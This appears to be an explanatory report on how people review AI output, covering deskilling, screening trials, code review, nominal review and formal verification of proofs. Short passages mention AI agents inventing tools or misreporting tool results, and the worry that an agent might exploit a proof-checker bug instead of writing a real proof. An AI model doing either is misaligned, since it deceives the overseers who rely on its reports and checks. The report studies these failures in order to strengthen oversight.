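| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
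| Began with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as people who had no AI. But they chose their own approach, and may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people remembered later.

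Students in another experiment learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The test had only five questions, so the first gain was about a third of a question per student. Students with access to AI also cheated more on the first test, which could account for up to about a third of that gain.

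The instructions may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could, while Contractor and Reyes told students to learn the topic and paid them partly for their results. A junior employee with a deadline is more like Shen and Tamkin's participants. The students who mainly had AI explain things also kept more of their advantage than those who had it write for them. Those who had AI write for them produced much better essays while they had access, but a week later, without it, their essays were no better than those of students who had never had it.

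Contractor and Reyes compared 13 randomised experiments and found that AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations on average. Gains often came from systems that acted as tutors, while losses often came from settings where AI could do the exercise for the learner. For example, high-school students with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but reduced later unaided performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

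Few studies have followed beginners into professional work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better on their own than conventionally trained doctors, but the study included only six doctors.

### When skill remains but confidence falls

Confidence can fall without any loss of skill, as it did in the Marburg trial. Shen and Tamkin cite a survey in which knowledge workers reported less confidence when using generative AI, though a survey cannot show that AI was the cause. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying of clinicians, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Their discomfort could reflect lost skill, lost confidence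 or both.

An employer can tell lost skill from growing deference to the system by testing reviewers without AI. If a doctor's unaided accuracy has held steady but they now defer to the system more often when it is wrong, more practice at reading scans is unlikely to help. Showing the doctor their own results beside the system's, including cases where the doctor was right and the system was wrong, may be more useful. No trial has compared these two responses. Asking doctors to judge their own skill is not enough, because people can misjudge what they know. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI scored higher on the tests but did not rate their knowledge any higher.

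### Where will senior reviewers come from?

Senior reviewers learned to spot mistakes largely by doing junior work and having their own mistakes corrected. If AI takes over that work, an organisation that has excellent reviewers now can end up with nobody to replace them. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants.

Suppose the health insurer from the earlier examples needs 20 senior doctors to review its AI system's decisions. Two leave each year, and a new recruit needs eight years of handling claims to replace one. If the insurer stops recruiting after 2026 because AI can do the junior work, it will notice no shortage until 2035, since earlier recruits will still be replacing the doctors who leave. If it starts recruiting again that year, the first replacements will be ready in 2043, when it will have lost 16 of its 20 reviewers. It could hire from competitors, unless they have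 all stopped recruiting too. Better AI might reduce the number of reviewers it needs, or help recruits learn faster, but the insurer would have to decide whether to keep recruiting years before it knew.

Junior staff can miss out on training even if they keep their jobs. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, found that most thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, research, and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. This saves senior staff time and may leave them better questions to answer, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice what a junior colleague has misunderstood.

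Medicine faces a similar problem. Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, write that trainees used to struggle to list possible diagnoses and then learned from the ones they had missed. Now a chatbot can give them a nearly complete list. Bajaj and Sakran argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may be able to relearn it, but one who never learned may not. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) summarises their article in *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026). The physician Rachael Bedard makes the same distinction between experts and trainees in *AI made me a better doctor*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times. These are opinions from people who know the training well, and the experiments with programmers and students give them some support.

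### How can reviewers keep their skills?

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, said at the conference Tanner covered that people once feared surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Over 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many complications without opening it. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that doctors who leave part of a task to AI can focus on other things, such as parts of the bowel the camera has not yet shown. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. Those skills include the ability to judge the AI's work, for as long as the organisation relies on experts to review it.

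The most common proposal for preserving skill is regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for practising doctors, in routine work or simulation, and also recommend separate audits of performance with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter in the same exchange, recommend sessions without AI for trainees. Mitchell and colleagues favour rotating reviewers and organising work so that they keep using their professional skills. None of them reports a trial of these measures.

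The Polish study does not clearly support scheduling work without AI, because the doctors were already doing a lot of it. The system was off for 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period. If the doctors did get worse, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it. If a difference in patients caused the fall instead, the study gives no reason to schedule such work. The doctors may have lacked feedback on their unaided work, since a doctor who overlooks a growth usually does not find out. A radiology department could provide feedback by having the doctor read a scan first and then running the AI before the report goes out, which would also protect the patient. This is harder in colonoscopy, where a growth found afterwards on the recording could mean a second procedure.

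Supporters of these measures often point to aviation. In their reply, the Polish researchers cite a study in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to handle cases regularly without AI, and 凤凰网 likens this to the US Federal Aviation Administration's recommendation that pilots regularly fly by hand. As 凤凰网 describes it, the recommendation sets no minimum number of hours.

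The comparison suits a hospital preparing for an outage, when doctors would have to do the whole job themselves, better than it suits everyday review. A pilot who flies by hand is practising what they will have to do if the autopilot fails, and the aircraft's response soon shows them their mistakes. A reviewer has to find a plausible error in work that looks finished, and reading scans from scratch is only part of that skill. Reviewers therefore also need practice at finding seeded errors, though the Berlin experiments do not show how often they would need it.

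Periodic tests can reveal a loss of skill but do not restore it. They need seeded errors or archived cases, because one person's ordinary work provides too little data to judge their skill. The Polish doctors averaged about 34 unaided colonoscopies each after AI was introduced. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old detection rate and about eight at the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

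The best-supported measure for beginners is to change how they use AI. The experiments support using systems that explain and give hints rather than systems that just give the answer, and Contractor and Reyes cite one in which students learned more from guided study with AI than from unguided access. An employer could have recruits attempt a case before they see the AI's answer, then discuss the differences with a senior colleague. This uses some of the time the AI was supposed to save, so a manager judged on this year's output has little reason to allow it.

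## How should review be organised?

Reviewers can check work properly only if they have enough time for each case. Suppose an AI system drafts 300 letters a day and a proper check takes 12 minutes. Checking every letter takes 60 hours, so the employer needs at least nine people who each review for seven hours. It will probably need more, because difficult letters take longer and few people can check drafts attentively for seven hours. If the employer assigns only three people, they have about four minutes per letter and must either skip part of the check or fall behind.

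### Checking a sample

The employer could have one person check 30 letters chosen at random, which takes six hours. If 5% of the drafts contain an error, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 78.5%

The 300 letters contain about 15 errors, and on average 13.5 of them are in the 270 letters that nobody reads. The reviewer will also miss some of the errors in the 30 that are read. If the reviewer catches 60% of them, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 60%, and about 14 faulty letters go out each day.

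Sampling is more useful for measuring the system's error rate than for correcting its work. In 20 working days the reviewer would check 600 letters. If they found 30 errors, the employer could estimate that between 3% and 7% of all drafts were wrong, and would probably notice if the rate later doubled. But a reviewer who catches only 60% of errors would find about 18 of those 30 and report a rate of 3%. People who check samples need more time per case than other reviewers, because the employer will apply their results to all the letters they did not read.

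A reviewer who checks a random sample of drafts spends most of their time on correct ones. Concentrating on the drafts most likely to be wrong would be more efficient, if the employer had a reliable way to identify them. Breast screening is the best-tested example of this approach.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial, a Swedish breast-screening trial, used an AI system called Transpara to decide which scans needed the usual two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the AI system could not clear a scan by itself.

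The radiologists could see Transpara's score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the image, but radiologists were instructed to turn these marks on only after reading the scan. The system flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were to recall the women concerned for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They could take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

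*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They include cancers that radiologists overlooked and cancers that grew later.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
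|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and almost all the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. It is less clear whether it also reduced missed cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This narrowly met the criterion the researchers had set in advance for accepting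 AI-supported screening, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more.

Finding 76 more cancers led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, possibly because some of the additional cancers would have come to light at a later screening and others would never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the trial found no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, the kind least likely to need treatment. But Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

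The procedure worked largely because Transpara ranked scans well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers radiologists found at screening. It gave that score to only 45.0% of interval cancers, so more than half of those would have gone to a single reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers. An update can therefore change which scans get a second reader, so a hospital should recheck its threshold when it installs a new version.

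Hospitals have divided the work in other ways. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. In a Korean study where a single radiologist read each scan, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. The review advises against using its pooled estimate from these two studies and MASAI, because they addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites increases in programmes outside randomised trials, from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany.

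### Why text and agents are different

An employer might want to treat AI-written letters in the same way, with two reviewers for risky drafts and one for the rest. The main obstacle is getting a reliable risk score. Transpara's score covers only whether a scan shows cancer, and researchers can check it against biopsies and cancer registries. A letter can be wrong in many ways, including by leaving something out, and a language model's stated confidence is not a tested measure of risk. The employer would first have to show on its own closed cases that drafts with low risk scores contain few errors.

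Mistakes in text are also less likely to be discovered. A missed cancer that grows will usually be diagnosed later, which is how the Swedish researchers could count interval cancers. But someone who wrongly loses a benefit may never learn that the letter contained a mistake.

A score for the final output of AI agents may not help the reviewer find the faulty step. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, give the example of agents that choose hospitals for a drug trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves the hospitals' past recruitment figures. But if the information passed between them omits the hospitals' current capacity, the final ranking may be misleading. An agent may also have acted before anyone sees a score, whereas a mammogram can wait for a second reader.

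Sánchez's review of AI in medicine found clear benefits for detection tasks such as reading mammograms but not for open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about diagnosis rests on the American trial in which access to GPT-4 hardly raised doctors' scores. A later trial with the same cases had better results, and it also tested whether the doctor or the AI system should answer first.

### Who should answer first?

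Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with them. Some saw the AI system's analysis before giving their own answers. The others answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and then decided whether to revise them. The system could also list where its opinion and the doctor's agreed and disagreed, and criticise each proposed diagnosis.

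Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI system's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own answers before seeing it. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the analysis, and the system alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

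This result does not show that reviewers should see the AI system's answer first. The system was more accurate than the doctors, and the researchers had not planted errors in its advice, so doctors who relied on it more would tend to score higher. The trial did not measure whether doctors noticed when the system was wrong, which is a reviewer's task. But an independent first judgement did not improve the catch rate in the Marburg trial either, so the evidence for this practice is weaker than one would expect from its popularity.

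The order also affected the AI system's answers. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the system's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, compared with 3% when it had not. The system copied the doctors' diagnoses despite instructions to ignore them. An employer can prevent this by running the system on the case alone, storing the result, and showing it to the expert after they have recorded an answer.

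Recording the expert's answer before showing the AI system's advice also lets the employer measure how the advice changes decisions. When doctors answered first and then saw the system's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Nobody could have identified those 12 cases if the doctors had seen the analysis before answering. If recording the expert's answer first is impractical for every case, an employer could do it for a random sample.

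### What kind of explanation helps?

The format of the AI's advice can matter more than the order. In another 2026 experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Gain in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often the advice was right |
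|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis | 12.2 percentage points | 80% |
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 75% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 2.5 points | 65% (first diagnosis on the list) |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most likely to follow correct advice. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses were the most likely to follow wrong advice, perhaps because they were less inclined to consider diagnoses that weren't on the list. This is awkward because doctors are used to working with lists of possible diagnoses.

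The step-by-step advice was also the most accurate. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the single diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the list. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better advice rather than easier checking.

Radiologists can check the claims in a model's written reasoning against the scan, even if that reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Reviewers without the original evidence can't do this, and may be persuaded just because the reasoning is detailed. For the 300 letters, a useful explanation would link each important statement to the page of the case file that supports it. The traffic-light ratings in the third Lahore trial suggest that separate warnings about doubtful advice may also help.

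### Referring difficult cases

Reviewers need a way to refer cases they cannot settle. In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist who was unsure could ask to meet with a colleague. ScreenTrustCAD also referred some scans automatically. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI result, and any scan the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

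The two rules catch different mistakes. The first helps only when reviewers know they are unsure. The second can catch a mistake that a reviewer made with confidence, if the AI system detects the risk. An employer could use both, and also refer a few randomly chosen cases to learn what they miss. It would have to allow for the time this takes. If reviewers refer 10% of the 300 letters and a senior colleague spends 20 minutes on each, the referrals take ten hours a day.

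The rules for reviewing an agent should depend on what it is able to do. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend stricter checks when an agent acts more independently, when its actions are hard to reverse or trace, and when they could affect patients more seriously. They judge independence by what an agent could do if its controls failed, not just by what its instructions allow. If an agent is allowed only to draft letters but has a login that can also send them, its deployer should treat it as an agent that can send letters, or give it a more limited login.

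They also argue that a deployer should not call a task low-risk just because a person reviews it. The deployer should first assess the risk without the reviewer, then test how much the reviewer reduces it.

### What should the log contain?

For a single output, the log should record the AI system's version and the evidence the reviewer opened, as well as the decisions and reasons discussed earlier. An agent's log has to cover more, and Burugupalli and colleagues suggest recording the sources the agent consulted, the tools it used, the decisions it left to people, and the points where a safeguard stopped it or referred the matter to someone. Their framework draws on existing standards and interviews with 18 experts, not on a trial of whether such logs help reviewers catch errors.

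The software that runs the agent should produce the log, not the agent itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents invented tools that did not exist, used real tools with the wrong settings, or misreported the results. A reviewer can detect misreported results only if the log stores what the tool returned. Suppose an agent writes that it searched a patient's pharmacy records and found no earlier prescription. The log should show the search terms and the full result, because a search under a misspelled name would also find nothing.

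### Code review under pressure

Software companies have faced a rapid increase in AI-written work. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

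Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and their median size grew from 35 to 61 lines. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The company managed mainly by having AI review pull requests. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Towards the end of the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

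The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviews may have caught the faults that people would have caught, or human reviewers may not have been preventing many reversals.

But a low reversal rate is only weak evidence of good code. Programmers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and they may not notice a security flaw or hard-to-maintain code until much later. The company's data did not include such defects or outages. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools, so other companies may have different results.

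Review has become thinner elsewhere as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. Comments per line also fell on changes with no sign of AI use, to 46% of the early 2024 level.

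AI reviewers may not relieve the pressure on human reviewers. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers found AI reviews useful for understanding changes and deciding where to look, but those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up. They also complained of larger changes and of colleagues who submitted AI-written code without taking enough care over it.

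Some companies have abandoned human code review. The same paper quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A company with this rule at least doesn't pretend that someone has checked the code, but it has to rely on its tests and other automated checks.

An employer could instead require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI had written about 90% of pull requests by the end of the study, so the rule would have covered nearly all of them. About half of the engineers whose rank was known were senior or above. Each of these senior engineers would have had to approve roughly 75 AI-written changes a month, or 15 hours of review at 12 minutes per change. That might be feasible if the employer reduced their other work. Otherwise, a rule limited to risky changes, such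 as those affecting payments or customer data, would give them a better chance of reading what they approve. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

### How to recognise nominal review

Review is nominal when people approve work without really checking it. Employers can look for signs of this in how long reviewers spend, how often they override the AI system, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch, though each of these measures can mislead.

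Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. A reviewer who approves a letter in 20 seconds has not done a 12-minute check. But speed alone does not prove carelessness. The radiologists at Northwestern Medicine finished about 30 seconds sooner with AI drafts, with no measured loss of accuracy. A reviewer may also leave a case open while answering email, so a long time does not prove care. Averages can hide rushed reviews. Someone who spends five seconds on each of 90 letters and 15 minutes on each of the other ten averages about a minute and a half. The employer should look at the whole range of times and compare them with the length and difficulty of the cases.

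A reviewer who never overrides the system may not be checking it. If 5% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, there is only about a 5% chance that they will find nothing to correct in 100 drafts. But if the system's error rate fell from 5% to 1%, a perfect reviewer's override rate would fall with it, so a falling override rate could mean that the system has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking. A normal override rate doesn't show that the reviewer is checking carefully either. If 15 of 300 drafts were wrong, someone who rejected 15 at random would have the expected override rate but on average would catch fewer than one of the errors. The employer therefore has to check whether the overrides were right, and should count corrections of substance separately from changes of wording.

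The catch rate on seeded errors is the most direct measure, because the employer knows which cases are wrong. But besides the problems with easy errors and false overrides described earlier, seeding makes errors more common and therefore probably easier to catch. If 1% of a system's drafts are wrong and the employer adds errors to another 3%, reviewers will see about four times as many errors as they would without the test. Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeded errors, and a high catch rate is weak evidence that they would catch kinds of error the test did not include.

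A second expert can check these measures by reviewing a random sample of approved cases without knowing that a colleague has approved them. This reveals real errors that the first reviewer missed, but it is slow. If 5% of drafts are wrong, and the first reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 4% of the correct drafts, about 2% of the approved drafts will still be wrong. The second expert would have to check about 470 of them to find ten missed errors, even if they caught every one. At 12 minutes each, this would take more than 13 working days.

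## What is left for an expert to check when a computer verifies the reasoning?

In formal verification, a computer checks that every step of an argument follows from stated rules and definitions. This can replace some of the most tedious parts of a review, because a computer does not tire or skip steps. An expert still has to confirm that the rules express what the organisation means and that the facts entered are true.

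### A refund policy as logic

A shop uses a chatbot to answer questions about refunds. Customers get their money back if they ask within 30 days of purchase and return the item in its original packaging. Two rules express this policy:

1. If the customer asks within 30 days and has the original packaging, the shop owes a refund.
2. If either condition fails, the shop does not owe a refund.

Suppose a customer bought a kettle 12 days ago and still has the box, and the chatbot tells them they can have a refund. A program called a solver takes these facts and the two rules, then searches for a situation that fits them all but in which the shop does not owe a refund. Rule 1 makes that impossible, so the answer is proved. If the chatbot gives the same answer to someone who bought a kettle 45 days ago, the solver rejects it, because under rule 2 the shop cannot owe that customer a refund.

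Now suppose that whoever translated the policy into logic wrote "or" instead of "and", so that customers qualify if they meet either condition.

| Days since purchase | Original packaging | Result under the real policy | Result with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | Refund | Refund |
| 12 | No | No refund | Refund |
| 45 | Yes | No refund | Refund |
| 45 | No | No refund | No refund |

The solver now accepts the wrong answer to the second customer and would reject the right one. It reasons correctly, but from a policy the shop never had. Someone who tested only the clearest cases, where a customer meets both conditions or neither, would not notice the error. A tester has to try cases where a customer meets only one condition, and should also try days 30 and 31.

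Stating part of a policy twice can help. If the shop had added a separate rule that nobody gets a refund after 30 days, that rule would have contradicted the faulty one in the 45-day case, and the solver could have reported the conflict.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks that applies this method to the output of language models. A deployer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into rules and variables. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the rule is that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave, and the variables are whether an employee is full-time, how many months they have worked and whether they are eligible.

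Suppose a full-time employee says they have worked for 18 months, and a chatbot replies that they can take leave. Several language models independently translate this exchange into values for the variables, and a solver checks those values against the rules. AWS says the solver's result will be correct if the translation is, but warns that the translation may contain errors. Its accuracy depends heavily on how the deployer describes each variable. If the description of length of service doesn't say that the unit is months, the models may turn "2 years" into 2 instead of 24.

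The tool can return seven kinds of result. The examples below assume a further rule that nobody else is eligible for leave.

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules prove the answer | A full-time employee of 18 months is told they are eligible |
| INVALID | The answer contradicts the rules | A full-time employee of 8 months is told they are eligible |
| SATISFIABLE | The answer is right under some conditions and wrong under others | An employee of 18 months, who has not said whether they are full-time, is told they are eligible |
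| IMPOSSIBLE | The stated facts, or the rules, contradict each other | An employee says they are both full-time and part-time |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The language models disagree about the meaning | Some models read "2 years" as 2 months and others as 24 |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text is more than the tool can process | A long answer combines many conditions |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The policy has no variables for the text | An employee asks about parking |

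AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the tool only returns findings and does not block wrong answers. Based on those findings, the deployer's own software has to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the employee for more information.

Subject experts do much of their work before the tool goes live. They get a "fidelity report" that links each rule and variable to statements in the source document. The report also includes scores for how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. AWS designed it for experts who don't read formal logic.

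Experts also test the rules. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends starting with situations that the tool generates from the rules, such as a full-time employee who is eligible after three months. The expert marks each situation as realistic or not. The tool can generate this wrong example because a rule that makes people eligible after 12 months does not by itself exclude anyone else. The deployer learns from the expert's objection that a rule is missing or incorrect. Experts then write sample questions and answers with the results they expect, which tests the translation as well as the rules.

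Small differences in wording are easy to miss. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives "at least 12 months of continuous service" as an example of a clear condition, but its sample formula requires more than 12 months. An employee who has worked for exactly 12 months meets the written condition but not the formula. In another example from AWS, the original rule left out length of service, so it made every full-time employee eligible.

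Some policies are too vague to translate well. AWS's examples include leave that is "subject to manager approval" and refunds handled "on a case-by-case basis". The tool also cannot check whether the facts it is given are true. If an employee claims 18 months' service when the payroll shows eight, the tool will still mark the answer that they can take leave as VALID. AWS warns that a student who uses a fake doctor's note to justify late homework might also get a VALID result if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake.

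AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that AI responses follow the deployer's rules, and AWS advertises verification accuracy of up to 99%. The guarantee applies to the solver, not to the translation. The 99% is the company's own figure, and "up to" implies that it is a best case. The tool's confidence score is the share of language models that agree on a translation. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the models can all make the same mistake.

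A deployer can get better evidence by testing the tool on deliberately wrong answers about its own policy. If experts write 300 such answers and the tool marks none of them VALID, the deployer can be 95% confident that the tool would accept fewer than 1% of similar wrong answers. The tool can also generate test questions from the source document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). This saves work, but experts should decide the right answers themselves, because a model that misread the document could repeat the mistake in the tests.

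### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Formal verification works best in mathematics, where definitions are exact and a proof does not depend on facts about a particular patient or customer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps.

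The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is ½. It bears on how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take 197 days.

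The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several separate programs had then checked the proof itself.

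The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran checks, with the help of an AI coding agent. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms were worth checking because a proof could otherwise assume something it was supposed to prove. Five days after the release, another Anthropic team posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed his checks.

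People used several checking programs because any one of them could have a bug. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked, but wrote con-leche because of the concern. It is one of two checkers used on the Riemann proof that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

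### What people had to confirm

None of these programs could establish that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so experts in Lean and number theory had to read it. Fortunately, the statement is short. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a commentary on the wording, counts 19 lines for the hypothesis and several related results, although they rely on definitions elsewhere in Mathlib.

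In ordinary language, Mathlib's statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. The exception for 1 is there because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib assigns one, about −0.977.

David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who describe this part of Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), had to correct the statement. Loeffler's first announcement left out the exception, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been zero, the statement would have been false even if the real hypothesis is true. The value is not zero, so the omission was harmless.

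Alpöge's release also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. Those statements were new and had not been in Mathlib, where others could have examined them. Artificial Wasteland shows that changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make two of them false, because some of the functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0. This is the same kind of slip as confusing "more than 12 months" with "at least 12 months".

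People usually notice a mistake that makes a theorem false, because they can't prove the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem stated for Lean's natural numbers instead of for positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove than the real conjecture is more dangerous. If the theorem included an impossible condition, for instance, it would apply to nothing, but every checker would still accept the proof.

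A correct formal proof may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume so.

Some statements are much harder to check than that of the Riemann hypothesis. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right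 is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.
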